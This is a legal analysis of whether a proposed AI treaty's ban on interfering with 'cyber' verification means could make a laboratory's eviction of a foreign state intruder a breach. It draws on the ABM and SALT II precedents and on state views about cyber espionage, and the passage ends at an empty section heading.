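# Whether evicting foreign intruders from AI networks could count as interference with verification

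## How a ban on interfering with verification could reach network defence

States that sign an arms control treaty need a way to check whether the other side is complying. Since the 1970s they have relied heavily on national technical means (NTM), a state's own equipment and methods for monitoring another state's compliance from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. NTM work only if the observed state doesn't interfere with them, so many treaties contain a non-interference clause, in which each party promises not to. A recent proposal for a treaty on artificial intelligence borrows this clause and adds "cyber" to the list of protected means. With that addition, a company that removes a foreign spy from its own computers might put its government in breach of the treaty.

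Suppose the United States and China have both joined a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs. The security staff of an American laboratory notice that someone is using an administrator's account at night to read the job logs of its largest computing cluster, and they trace the activity to a Chinese intelligence service. The same account can reach the storage that holds the laboratory's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The staff want to cancel the account, rebuild the servers the intruder touched and repair the software flaw that let the intruder in. Once they do, Beijing complains that its service was reading the logs to count training runs, that the treaty protects this kind of checking, and that Washington has blocked it. The same dispute could arise with the two countries' roles reversed.

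Cyber collection means gathering information through computer networks. It is an intrusion when it involves unauthorised access to the target's systems. The laboratory's staff are planning an eviction, which means removing the intruder and closing the access it used. Part of that work is patching, the repair of software flaws, which laboratories also do routinely when they have no intruder in mind. The staff most fear exfiltration, the copying of data out of the network without permission.

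### The three promises of 1972

The wording at issue goes back to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, it was the first treaty to forbid interference with another party's NTM. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002 after the United States withdrew, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but by then negotiators had used similar language in several other treaties.

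Article XII has three paragraphs. The first requires each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", and to do so "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The second, the non-interference clause, commits each party "not to interfere with" the other side's national technical means if they are "operating in accordance with paragraph 1 of this article", so the promise does not cover unlawful means. The third, the non-concealment clause, commits each party "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". It exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so that neither side had to change how it already built and repaired things.

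The non-interference clause forbids blinding a satellite with a laser, because that is an act against the observer's instrument. Pulling a cover over a missile launcher hides it from the satellite without affecting the instrument, so it falls under the non-concealment clause instead.

The ABM Treaty defines neither "national technical means" (NTM) nor "interfere". In its letter of 10 June 1972 submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) gave interference with a satellite in orbit as its one example of what the non-interference clause would prohibit. The letter also mentions radars that serve as NTM. Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, also described the ABM clauses as protecting monitoring satellites. A satellite in orbit belongs to the observer and stays off the observed state's property. None of these texts deals with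 an instrument that the observer has placed inside the observed state's own equipment.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers only intentional interference. The Department of State described Article XII as a ban on "intentional interference", although the article's second paragraph does not include the word "intentional". Article XIII set up a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties raise compliance questions in confidence, and one of its tasks was to consider "unintended interference". Together, these suggest that an accidental disturbance was a matter for discussion and not a breach in itself. That would matter to a laboratory that patches a flaw without knowing that anyone is using it.

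### A draft AI treaty that protects "cyber" means

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a full draft treaty with commentary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps in a computation) and requires monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Chip clusters with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in declared facilities. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training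 methods. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing or what a small research team is working on, and this is presumably one reason the draft includes a wider list of means of verification.

This text is a proposal, which Scher and colleagues offer as an illustration for negotiators and experts to revise. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. No AI treaty known to be in force in early December 2026 contains a non-interference clause of this kind. Public discussion in the preceding months was still about what states ought to negotiate, and when. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, urged lawyers to begin work on international regulation, while Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, sketched a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable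 brakes. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, wrote that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing at all. The MIRI draft is of interest because it contains actual treaty language, which a future negotiator may well copy.

Article II(17) of the draft defines national technical means (NTM) as including "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties employ "for verification consistent with this Agreement". Article X(1)(b) then repeats the ABM promises almost word for word. Parties use their NTM in accordance with international law, and undertake not to interfere with other parties' NTM that operate on those terms or to use deliberate concealment measures that impede verification.

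Scher and colleagues left out a sentence from 1972 that exempted current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices. An equivalent for AI might have covered the security routines that a laboratory already had when the treaty took effect. The draft also has no security exception, which would keep protective measures lawful despite the non-interference and non-concealment clauses.

### The argument that eviction is a breach

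A government whose intelligence service had just lost its access could build its complaint on these provisions as follows:

1. Cyber collection is a national technical means, and Article X(1)(b) protects it.
2. Eviction stops the collection.
3. To stop a protected means from working is to interfere with it.
4. The party whose laboratory evicted the intruder has therefore broken its promise.

Each of the four is open to dispute, some more seriously than others.

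To argue that an intrusion is a protected means of verification, the complaining government would start from the plain word "cyber" and add what Article X provides about who does the checking. Parties verify "using their own capabilities, including intelligence community resources", and Article X(4) has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that builds on the existing capabilities of their intelligence services. The notes to Article III state the aim of meeting each side's need for assurance while "not at all hampering pre-existing efforts at intelligence gathering". Intelligence services commonly break into networks, and an eviction plainly hampers that work. This is probably the best textual support the complaint has.

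The end of the definition counts against the broader reading. The phrase "other remote-sensing capabilities" implies that the items before it are remote-sensing capabilities too, and lawyers commonly interpret the items in a list in light of the general words that end it. Remote sensing is observation from a distance, and a program that an intruder has installed on a laboratory's server does not fit that description well. The word "cyber" would still cover something on this narrower reading, since a state can learn a good deal without breaking in, for instance by probing machines that face the public internet or by measuring the traffic that enters and leaves a data centre.

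The commentary also suggests that the drafters did not intend a right to remain inside a rival's network. Where Scher and colleagues explain the precedents for Article X, they describe NTM as "satellite imagery, signals collection, and other remote sensing" and do not mention cyber operations. An appendix on locating AI chips discusses eleven methods, including sales records, power consumption, interviews and informants, but not network intrusion. That omission is limited evidence, because the appendix deals with finding chips and does not cover every way of checking a ban on research. Still, it would be odd for the drafters to have intended such a right without once describing its use.

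Two conditions narrow the protection further. The means must serve verification, so copying model weights in order to run the model is not covered. The means must also operate consistently with international law, and lawyers disagree about whether peacetime cyber espionage does. If an intrusion fails either condition, the non-interference clause does not protect it. However, the laboratory will seldom know whether an intrusion is protected, because an account used to read job logs can later be used to copy weights.

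Whether eviction stops the collection is mostly a question of fact. The defending government might answer that the foreign service keeps its satellites, its other footholds and its skilled staff, and that Article II(17) protects "capabilities" rather than any particular access. This answer seems weak, since the clause would hardly permit a state to shoot down one satellite out of ten on the ground that nine remained.

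It is harder to decide whether stopping the collection amounts to interference, because the draft, like the ABM Treaty, does not define "interfere". The intruder's software is the observer's instrument, like the satellite, and deleting it disables that instrument. But the software runs on the laboratory's machine, and from the laboratory's side, cancelling a stolen password is routine security work on its own systems. The 1972 arrangement depended on being able to tell the observer's instrument from the observed state's property, but an intrusion places the instrument inside that property.

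Even if the defending government establishes that eviction counts as housekeeping, the complaint can shift to the non-concealment clause. The eviction was deliberate and stopped the foreign service from seeing the logs, so it could count as a concealment measure. The laboratory would reply that it acted to keep thieves away from the weights and that any effect on verification was incidental. The draft does not settle whether purpose or effect decides the matter, and without the old exemption for current practices, the laboratory cannot defend the eviction just by showing that it has always worked this way.

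What the laboratory knows matters under both clauses. If interference must be intentional, as the Department of State assumed in 1972, a routine patch that happens to shut out an unnoticed intruder should not count. An eviction is more likely to count, and the risk grows as the laboratory learns more about the intruder. Staff who have identified it as the treaty partner's intelligence service, and have seen it reading training logs, can no longer call the effect on verification accidental. A legal test based on intent alone would therefore give laboratories a reason not to investigate who is in their networks.

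Even if a laboratory's act counts as interference, its government may not be in breach, a gap that the drafters may not have noticed. In Article X(1)(b), "each Party" undertakes not to interfere, and the parties are states. Elsewhere the draft expressly requires states to restrain private actors. Under Article IV a party must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits, and Article VIII contains a similar duty for prohibited research. The non-interference clause has no such words. A company that finds and removes an intruder by itself is arguably not the party, and its government has not promised to restrain it. This argument is much weaker if a government agency discovered the intruder, warned the company or helped with the removal, as may well happen when the intruder is a foreign intelligence service. It is also weak for a laboratory that the state runs.

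If a country loses the argument and is found in violation, the draft's Executive Council may respond under Article XI with extra monitoring, a demand to give up AI hardware, or a call for sanctions. The Council would at first be made up of the United States and China.

### What the draft provides about access to models

Several other articles suggest that verification was not meant to give one party the other's models. Inspectors at a monitored training run may not take storage devices or data out of the facility. Staff of the Coalition Technical Body, the organisation that would coordinate verification, see training data only under supervision, with safeguards against duplication. Under Article XIII(2), which covers the technical body's tests of new models, parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. It would be strange if an intelligence service could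 lawfully copy a model's weights over the network when inspectors may not carry them out of the building.

However, these rules cover only inspections, supervised access and official tests, so the complaining government can argue that the drafters knew how to restrict access and placed no such restriction on NTM. The draft is also inconsistent about models. Article IV(2) requires a party to give the technical body checkpoints (saved copies of a model, which contain its weights) on request for monitored runs, and Article X(4) has the technical body pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. Read literally, this gives both governments what Article XIII(2) withholds. A drafter would want to fix that conflict whatever happens to the word "cyber".

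An intruder who damages a training run cannot claim to be using NTM, because Article XII(3) lists "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" among the Protective Actions, the forcible measures that a party may take as a last resort against someone who is building superintelligence. A party that takes them must have credible evidence of a violation and publish a statement of its reasons. This distinction does not help the laboratory much when it discovers an intruder, since someone with enough access to read a system's files often has enough to alter them.

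Scher and colleagues also assume that software will be patched. They suggest bundling location-tracking software for chips with "essential security patches", so that owners have a reason to install it. Drafters who rely on patches to spread a verification tool can hardly have meant the non-interference clause to forbid patching in general. However, the suggestion concerns the chips' own built-in software and has no bearing on evicting a known intruder.

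*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same definition of NTM and the same two promises as the November 2025 agreement. However, it gives most of the monitoring to a new international agency, and its Article X omits both the sentence about intelligence community resources and the separate American and Chinese verification efforts. This weakens the case that an intrusion would be protected, though "cyber" appears in both versions. Its drafters also describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law", which is a reason not to rely heavily on their choice of a single word. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 still presents the November 2025 agreement and reports no change to the clause. It describes Article X as requiring signatories to refrain from interference, and confirms that the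 United States and China would verify with their own intelligence capabilities.

No article in the November 2025 text obliges a party to secure model weights. The technical body must keep its own information safe, and MIRI mentions security standards for the monitored facilities, but neither requires states to protect weights from theft. The closest the text comes is in an appendix on steps that governments could take today, where Scher and colleagues advise them to "enhance security for current and future AI projects" against "third parties including terrorists or rogue states", categories that don't include a treaty partner. Another appendix describes how the two countries might approach an agreement in stages. They would exchange yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems without sharing weights, but this appendix doesn't require anyone to guard the weights either.

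The draft's lack of a duty to protect model weights weakens an accused government's defence more than the word "cyber" does. With such a duty, a government accused over an eviction could reply that it had done what the treaty required, and whoever judged the dispute would have to reconcile two duties of equal rank. As the text stands, the accuser can cite an express promise not to interfere, and the government has to argue from the closing words of a definition and from rules written for inspectors.

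## Whether the treaty protects the intrusion at all

Both the 1972 treaty and the MIRI draft protect a party's means of verification only if their use is lawful. The 1972 treaty requires use "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". A drafter or judge should therefore consider whether the intrusion was lawful before turning to the eviction. If the Chinese service in the opening example broke international law by entering the laboratory's network, Washington did not breach the clause when the laboratory cut off its access.

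The same should hold for the non-concealment clause. The 1972 version of that clause does not repeat the condition of lawful use, so a complaining government might rely on it instead. But Scher and colleagues' definition of national technical means applies to both promises, and it excludes an intrusion that violates the agreement's requirement of lawful use.

The intruder almost certainly broke American criminal law, but the condition refers to international law. Broeders and Kavanagh (2023) point out in *Shades of Grey*, a policy brief on cyber intelligence, that almost all states criminalise foreign espionage on their own territory, and that some also give their own services a legal basis for spying abroad. Governments disagree about how international law applies to unauthorised access to computers.

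The words "generally recognized" add a difficulty, because a complaining government could argue that a rule on which states disagree is not a generally recognised principle. An intrusion might then violate the rule and still satisfy the condition. The defending government would answer that the principle at stake is territorial sovereignty, which nearly every state recognises, and that states disagree only about how it applies to computers. That answer is fair, but whether the intrusion satisfies the condition would still depend on that disputed question.

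### Unauthorised access as a violation in itself

The African Union takes the strictest view. In a common position of 29 January 2024, on behalf of its 55 member states, it declared "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure on another state's territory unlawful, however little harm it causes. The African Union reasoned that states differ enormously in technical skill, so a rule that tolerated harmless intrusions would in practice benefit only the most powerful. The text appears in *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, published by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited institute.

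The legal argument for this view starts from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, cites the judgment and argues that copying data from a server is an exercise of power where the server is located, even if the spy is abroad, and that the target state's own police would often need a court order to do the same.

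The general rule does not require damage either. An aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if it harms nothing, and so does a police force that investigates a crime abroad without consent. When a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over the United States in early 2023, American officials called its presence "a clear violation of our sovereignty" without alleging any damage. Terry concludes that anyone who wants a more lenient rule for computers has to show that states have created one, and that this cannot be shown because too many states have rejected such a rule.

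On the African Union's view, the laboratory's government wins because the intruder had no authority to use the administrator's account and the servers are in the United States. It doesn't matter that the laboratory is a private company, that the intruder broke nothing, or that Beijing only wanted to count training runs.

Commentators usually put France and Austria in this group too, but their support is less firm than the African Union's. France holds that an intrusion can violate sovereignty without causing harm. It has also said, as Broeders and Kavanagh report, that cyber espionage is not illegal in itself, although it may become so in connection with another wrongful act. Austria wrote in 2024 that cyber espionage, including industrial espionage against companies, "may also violate the state's sovereignty", according to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*. This is weaker than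 the African Union's "any". An analysis in Just Security, a legal journal, reads the Austrian statement as close to the African Union's, because spying on a company does not usurp a function of government and, without physical effects, does not damage territory. It also criticises Austria for not explaining why only some intrusions would count.

### The view that only harmful effects count

Most Western governments accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace but think that only intrusions with certain effects violate it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the standard statement of this view, sets out how a group of legal experts believed existing law applies to cyber operations. It is not binding, but governments often follow it. The experts judged an operation by how far it infringes the target's territorial integrity, above all through physical damage or loss of functionality,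 and by whether it interferes with a function that belongs to government. They thought peacetime espionage was not unlawful in itself, though the method might be.

Japan took a position of this type in 2021. The Czech Republic also takes one in its *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace*, which commits it to assessing each case separately and judging the severity of cyber effects by the same criteria as physical ones.

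The best argument for this view comes from how states behave. They have spied on one another remotely for decades, and when they denounce an operation they seldom name a legal rule it broke, as Broeders and Kavanagh observe. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have gone further and said that pure espionage is not wrongful, according to Just Security. Another argument is that a state may photograph another from orbit without breaking any rule, and a remote login can seem closer to that than to a spy crossing the border. Terry's case depends on the opposite assumption, that a remote login is an act on foreign territory. If that is right, the Tallinn experts do bear the burden of proving an exception, but otherwise there is no violation to excuse.

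Under the effects test, an intruder who connects from abroad, reads the job logs and leaves the cluster running as before has probably done nothing unlawful. The intrusion would then meet the condition in the non-interference clause, and Beijing's complaint could go on to the next stage.

Small changes to the facts can reverse that result. *The Liberty to Spy* (Lubin, 2020) describes an example from the manual in which an agent secretly enters a country and loads spyware from a USB stick. The experts considered this a violation of sovereignty because the agent was physically present. If the Chinese service had obtained the administrator's account through an agent who planted a device in the laboratory's offices, its access would be unlawful even on the Tallinn view. The experts could not agree on whether placing malicious software in a system is a violation if it has no further effect. An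 intruder who relies on a stolen password therefore has a stronger legal position than one who installs a hidden program, although the laboratory may need days of investigation to tell which kind it faces.

The clean-up might itself count as an effect of the intrusion. In Austria's worked example, a ministry discovers a spy in its system, shuts everything down and runs a temporary replacement while it cleans the original. Austria says that the spying would violate the sovereignty of the ministry's state. By the same reasoning, many intrusions into the laboratory's network would become unlawful once staff rebuilt the affected servers, and the eviction would prove the violation. Beijing would object that a laboratory cannot make a lawful act unlawful by overreacting to it. The objection has some force if the staff closed a whole data centre over one stolen password, but much less if the intruder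 was so well hidden that only a rebuild would remove it.

### The view that sovereignty is not a separate rule

The United Kingdom has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is a principle from which other rules derive, and that no separate rule against violating it has yet formed in cyberspace. That leaves the ban on intervention, which requires coercion, meaning pressure on a state to change a decision it is entitled to make freely. Secretly reading job logs puts no pressure on anyone, so the intrusion is lawful on this view too. It is more clearly lawful than under the effects test, because loss of functionality would not by itself make it a violation.

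Much of the evidence for the effects test also supports the British position. States break into each other's networks constantly, and it is hard to call a rule customary law when they ignore it in practice and rarely invoke it in their protests. But few governments have agreed with the British. Terry records that France, Germany and Canada explicitly rejected their view, and that when NATO's members described sovereignty as a rule in their 2020 doctrine on cyber operations, the United Kingdom had to add a reservation.

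The United States has not settled on a position. Terry reads speeches by State Department legal advisers in 2012 and 2016 as suggesting that violating another state's sovereignty was unlawful. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel saw "some similarities" between the American view and the British one. In its official statement of 2021, the United States said only that a cyber operation may violate international law in certain circumstances.

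In the opening example, the parties would be the United States and China, and each government's published view of the law would favor the other side. To win on the condition, Washington would have to show that the Chinese intrusion was unlawful, although it has said that pure espionage is not. Beijing would have to show that the intrusion was lawful, although it has said that no state shall engage in "ICT-enabled espionage" (ICT is information and communications technology) against another. If the roles were reversed and an American service lost its access to a Chinese laboratory, both could argue consistently with their past statements, and a judge would have to choose between their views.

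By complaining about an eviction, Beijing would also weaken the rule it would want to invoke the next time it found a foreign service in its own networks. States usually deny their intrusions, and under the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua* (1986), a state that breaks a customary rule while denying the conduct leaves the rule intact. The rule is weakened when a state claims a right to act as it did. A government that complains about an eviction makes that claim, because it has to admit the intrusion and assert a right to it.

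No court has ruled on which view is correct. Terry thinks that the African Union's statement makes the effects test very difficult to defend as current law. That may be too confident. More than 30 governments had published positions by the middle of 2024, and according to Just Security most of them did not mention espionage. State practice is also mostly secret, so it is hard to establish the consistent practice that a customary rule needs. If a drafter relies on the phrase "international law" to settle how evictions are treated, the result will depend on which view the judge holds.

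### What a permissive rule means for model weights

Some states wanted to keep intrusion lawful for the sake of their own intelligence services. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026), a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, argues that this choice now works against them. Kurosaki describes a trade-off between protection from foreign intrusion and freedom to intrude on others. The United Kingdom and the United States chose freedom when they had more to gain than to lose. Both have since come to treat AI systems as strategic assets. The American government even created an export control on advanced model weights because it judged that their spread affected national security, though it withdrew the rule in May 2025.

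The legal tests were not designed for the theft of model weights. A thief who copies weights leaves the laboratory's computers running normally, so there is no damage or loss of functionality to meet the effects test. The theft also falls outside the British approach, because it takes something valuable from a state without forcing the state into any decision. Kurosaki compares it with the theft of more than 21 million background-investigation records from the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015, which a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki writes that those records were information about capability, whereas model weights are the capability itself.

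A state that cannot call the theft unlawful also cannot take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state may use to make a wrongdoer stop. It can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats and indict the hackers, but only after the weights have been stolen. Kurosaki believes customary law is moving towards the African Union's view and that AI will speed this up, but does not say that Washington must adopt that view.

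Kurosaki's argument is about remedies after a theft, but it becomes more serious once a treaty contains a non-interference clause. Today a laboratory that expels a spy from its own servers needs no justification in international law, whether or not the spying is lawful, because its government has no obligation to leave the spy alone. Under the clause, whether the eviction is allowed would depend partly on whether the spying was lawful. A government that had insisted for years that quiet intrusions are lawful would have weakened its own defence, and could be found in violation of the treaty as well as left without a remedy. The clause would still not protect the theft of weights, but an intruder who had so far only read logs would benefit fully from the view that quiet intrusions are lawful.

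### Whether naming "cyber" amounts to consent

A complaining government could avoid the debate about sovereignty by arguing that the other state consented to the intrusion. Consent makes lawful what would otherwise be a trespass, and the *Lotus* rule itself allows for permission. On this argument, two states that sign a treaty listing "cyber" among the means of verification have agreed to each other's intrusions, and the general law no longer matters between them. Some scholarship supports this. Lubin describes the ABM Treaty and its companion agreement on offensive missiles as a framework for "reciprocal spying", and regards "national technical means" as a euphemism.

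The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the usual rules for testing such an argument. China is a party to it, and the United States never ratified it but accepts many of its provisions as customary law. Under Article 31, a judge interprets a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The judge also considers later practice that shows what the parties agreed and other rules of international law that bind them. Under Article 32, the judge may use the negotiating record to confirm the meaning, or to settle it if it is still ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

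The treaty's text offers little support for the consent argument. The word "cyber" appears in a definition, which identifies kinds of capability but does not permit their use. Any permission comes from the article on verification, which also requires parties to act in accordance with international law. If listing a method made every use of it lawful, that requirement would have no effect, and judges generally prefer a reading that gives every word some effect.

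The draft also lists aerial capabilities, yet nobody would suppose that this lets a party send spy planes over the other's territory without asking. States that want to allow such flights do so expressly. The Treaty on Open Skies (1992), for example, permits unarmed observation flights over its members' territory and regulates the number of flights, the notice and the sensors in detail. The comparison shows that naming a method is different from consenting to every use of it. It does not prove that an unauthorised login is unlawful, because the rule on networks, unlike the rule on airspace, is not settled.

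The word "cyber" would still have meaning if it excluded intrusion, though a government that accepts all this may argue otherwise. Without breaking in, states can do much more than probe public-facing machines and measure traffic. A state can read public code repositories, job advertisements and the records that show who controls which internet addresses. It can intercept communications that pass through its own territory, which the Tallinn experts regarded as lawful, or use its own laws to obtain data from cloud companies based there. Broeders and Kavanagh count cable landing stations and large cloud providers among intelligence services' richest sources. The host state could also agree to give the other party a live feed from its data centres.

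The complaining government might reply that "signals", another word in the list, already covers interception. That is partly true, but reading a public repository or querying a server that answers everyone is not signals interception, so "cyber" still adds something. The list contains overlapping terms in any case, such as "satellite" and "imagery".

The context supports the same reading. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the Executive Council approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and takes its proactive decisions by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so each appears to have a veto over inspections of its own laboratories. Article VII allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. A right to break into the same laboratories over the network without notice would make both safeguards pointless.

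The complaining government's best argument rests on the treaty's purpose. According to the preamble, the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties", and an intruder in a computing cluster can see things that satellites cannot. Yet the treaty is also meant to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and an intruder's access close to the model weights puts that aim at risk. Scher and colleagues write that checks on banned research should use "non-invasive measures", although they include intelligence gathering among the methods. A judge can use a treaty's purpose to choose between plausible readings of its text, but would find it harder to use that purpose to create an unwritten right to enter another state's networks.

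Courts are also reluctant to find that a treaty has set aside an important customary rule unless it does so expressly. In the 1989 *ELSI* case between the United States and Italy, a chamber of the International Court of Justice refused to accept that a treaty had silently dispensed with such a rule, which concerned the use of local courts. The same reasoning would apply to sovereignty, at least for a judge who thinks that sovereignty forbids the intrusion.

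Two kinds of evidence could still support the consent argument. If the negotiating record showed that both delegations had discussed network intrusions and meant to protect them, Article 32 would let a judge take that into account, and Article 31 allows for a special meaning if the parties intended one. If the parties had openly tolerated each other's intrusions for several years, that might also show an agreement, though secret operations and public denials would not. Without such evidence, "cyber" is better read as covering only collection without unauthorised access. Even if consent were proven, it would extend only as far as its terms, so a party that had agreed to the inspection of training logs would not have agreed to the theft of a model.

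### Permission to spy and a duty to allow it

Arguments about evictions tend to conflate the claim that a state may spy with the claim that its target must let it. The effects test and the British view support the first claim but imply nothing about what the target must tolerate.

Lubin explains the difference using the work of Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist. Hohfeld distinguished a claim-right, which places a duty on someone else, from a liberty, which is only the absence of a duty to refrain. A runner is at liberty to win a race, but the other runners have no duty to let her. Lubin argues that states have a liberty to spy on each other in peacetime, partly because treaties and international bodies depend on intelligence. The target is also at liberty to respond with counter-espionage, criminal trials or the expulsion of diplomats. A liberty fits the facts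 better than a claim-right would, because it allows governments to spy abroad and prosecute foreign spies at home without being inconsistent.

A lawful intrusion does not by itself make the eviction wrongful. Even if a judge fully adopted the British view and held that the Chinese service broke no rule by reading the logs, the laboratory would still have been free to lock it out, unless its government had promised otherwise.

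The treaty may contain such a promise. States are already free to photograph missile silos from orbit, for example, and a non-interference clause adds a duty on the other side to leave the satellite alone. Lubin accepts that treaties can do this, and reads Open Skies as granting an affirmative right to spy from the air and strongly limiting members' ability to interfere. Beijing therefore needs to prove more than that espionage is lawful, and it is not enough for Washington to reply that a freedom to spy places no duty on other states. Beijing has to show both that the promise covers this method of collection and that expelling an intruder is an act the parties promised not to commit. On the better reading of "cyber", the promise does not cover this method.

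## What earlier treaties counted as interference and concealment

Suppose a judge decides, against the better reading, that the word "cyber" does protect the Chinese service's access to the job logs. The judge must then decide whether the eviction was interference or concealment. The MIRI draft defines neither word, so the judge would probably look at what they meant in the treaties from which Scher and colleagues took them. The most detailed of these from the 1970s is SALT II, an American-Soviet treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in 1979, together with agreed statements and common understandings that explain its terms. The US Senate never approved it and it never entered into force. China had no part in it and could object that its history binds nobody else. SALT II is still the best evidence of what two rival governments thought the promises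 against interference and concealment covered.

### Why the charge of interference is harder to answer

Article XV of SALT II repeats the 1972 promises almost word for word. As in 1972, the word "deliberate" appears in the paragraph on concealment but not in the one on interference.

An agreed statement attached to the article defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This is narrower than the phrase alone, because the act must be aimed at hindering verification. A laboratory that rebuilds a server acts deliberately, but staff who do it to keep a thief away from the model weights have a different aim, even if they know that a foreign service will lose sight of the logs. Beijing might answer that anyone who goes ahead knowing the result has impeded verification deliberately. That reading is possible, but "deliberately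 to hinder" more naturally describes a purpose. The MIRI draft copies the phrase "deliberate concealment measures" without the definition, so the laboratory's government could cite the agreed statement only as evidence of what the phrase usually means.

The exemption for current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices is also in the paragraph on concealment. Its opening words, "This obligation", refer to the promise just before it. The paragraph on interference has no exemption.

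The laboratory would naturally argue in its defence that it acted to protect the weights and that it has always cancelled stolen passwords. Under the 1979 text, both are defences to a charge of concealment, but neither has an obvious basis in the paragraph on interference. Beijing's lawyers would therefore do better to call the eviction interference.

They could also argue that an innocent purpose is no defense to a charge of interference, because Article XVII(2)(c) of SALT II keeps "unintended interference" among the matters for the consultative commission. They would be right that interference can be unintended, but SALT II strengthens the case that unintended interference does not break the treaty. The same provision also covers "unintended impeding of verification", which the 1972 version did not mention. Unintended impeding cannot breach a rule that forbids only deliberate concealment,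 so the commission's task plainly included events that were not violations. Compliance questions also have a separate provision, Article XVII(2)(a).

This helps with a routine patch but much less with an eviction, because the staff mean to end the intruder's access, whatever their reasons. The judge considers those reasons under the concealment paragraph, but under the interference paragraph may consider only whether the staff meant to end the access, which they did. The laboratory's government would therefore need to show that closing off access is not "interference" at all, and it can draw on how the superpowers used the word in their disputes.

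### The shelters over American missile silos

A State Department report of July 1979, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), describes a treaty dispute over the shelters that protected crews from the weather while they worked on open Minuteman missile silos in the United States. From 1962 to 1972 the crews used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, when they began to modernise and harden the silos, they changed to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

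The Soviet Union complained that the shelters could amount to deliberate concealment under the Interim Agreement, the 1972 companion to the ABM Treaty, which limited offensive missiles and contained the same promises about verification. The United States replied that the shelters kept out the weather and were not intended to conceal anything. The two governments discussed the matter in the consultative commission in Geneva, which had no judge and could resolve a complaint only if the American and Soviet delegations agreed.

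In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half, though they were still about twice as large as the biggest older ones. The Soviets said that the smaller shelters also impeded verification, but the Americans refused to do more. In November 1978 the Soviets raised the issue again in the SALT II negotiations. They complained that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from silos for the Minuteman III, which carried several warheads. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979.

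The negotiators then added a common understanding to Article XV of SALT II that bans shelters over missile silos if they impede verification, without mentioning intent. The understanding describes this as a duty "in addition to" the ban on deliberate concealment. That wording let the United States keep maintaining that its shelters had never been deliberate concealment, and it gave the Soviet Union a rule that depended only on effect. The laboratory's government could argue from this that an innocent purpose is a valid defence unless the parties have expressly removed it, and that the MIRI draft does not remove it for security measures.

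Although Washington believed the shelters were lawful, it gave them up because the Soviets could not see what they wanted to see. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner from 1973 to 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the shelters were the only "legitimate and real" concern the Soviets had raised. A government that wins the argument about purpose might still come under pressure to change what its AI laboratories do.

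The dispute also exposed a weakness in the exemption for current practices. The small shelters were in use when the parties signed the 1972 agreements, but the large ones came a year later. Perhaps for this reason, the State Department's report bases the American case on the shelters' purpose rather than on the exemption. Security practices change much faster than silo maintenance, and a laboratory that replaced its login system a year after a treaty took effect would face the same doubt about whether the exemption applied.

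A Soviet cover led to a similar exchange in early 1977, when the Americans saw a large net over a missile test launcher that was being converted. They complained that the net could stop them from checking the launcher's dimensions. The Soviets denied that the agreement applied, but then took the net down. In the State Department's account of the two episodes, the complaints are about concealment, and neither government is recorded as calling a cover over the other's launcher "interference".

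### The dispute over missile telemetry

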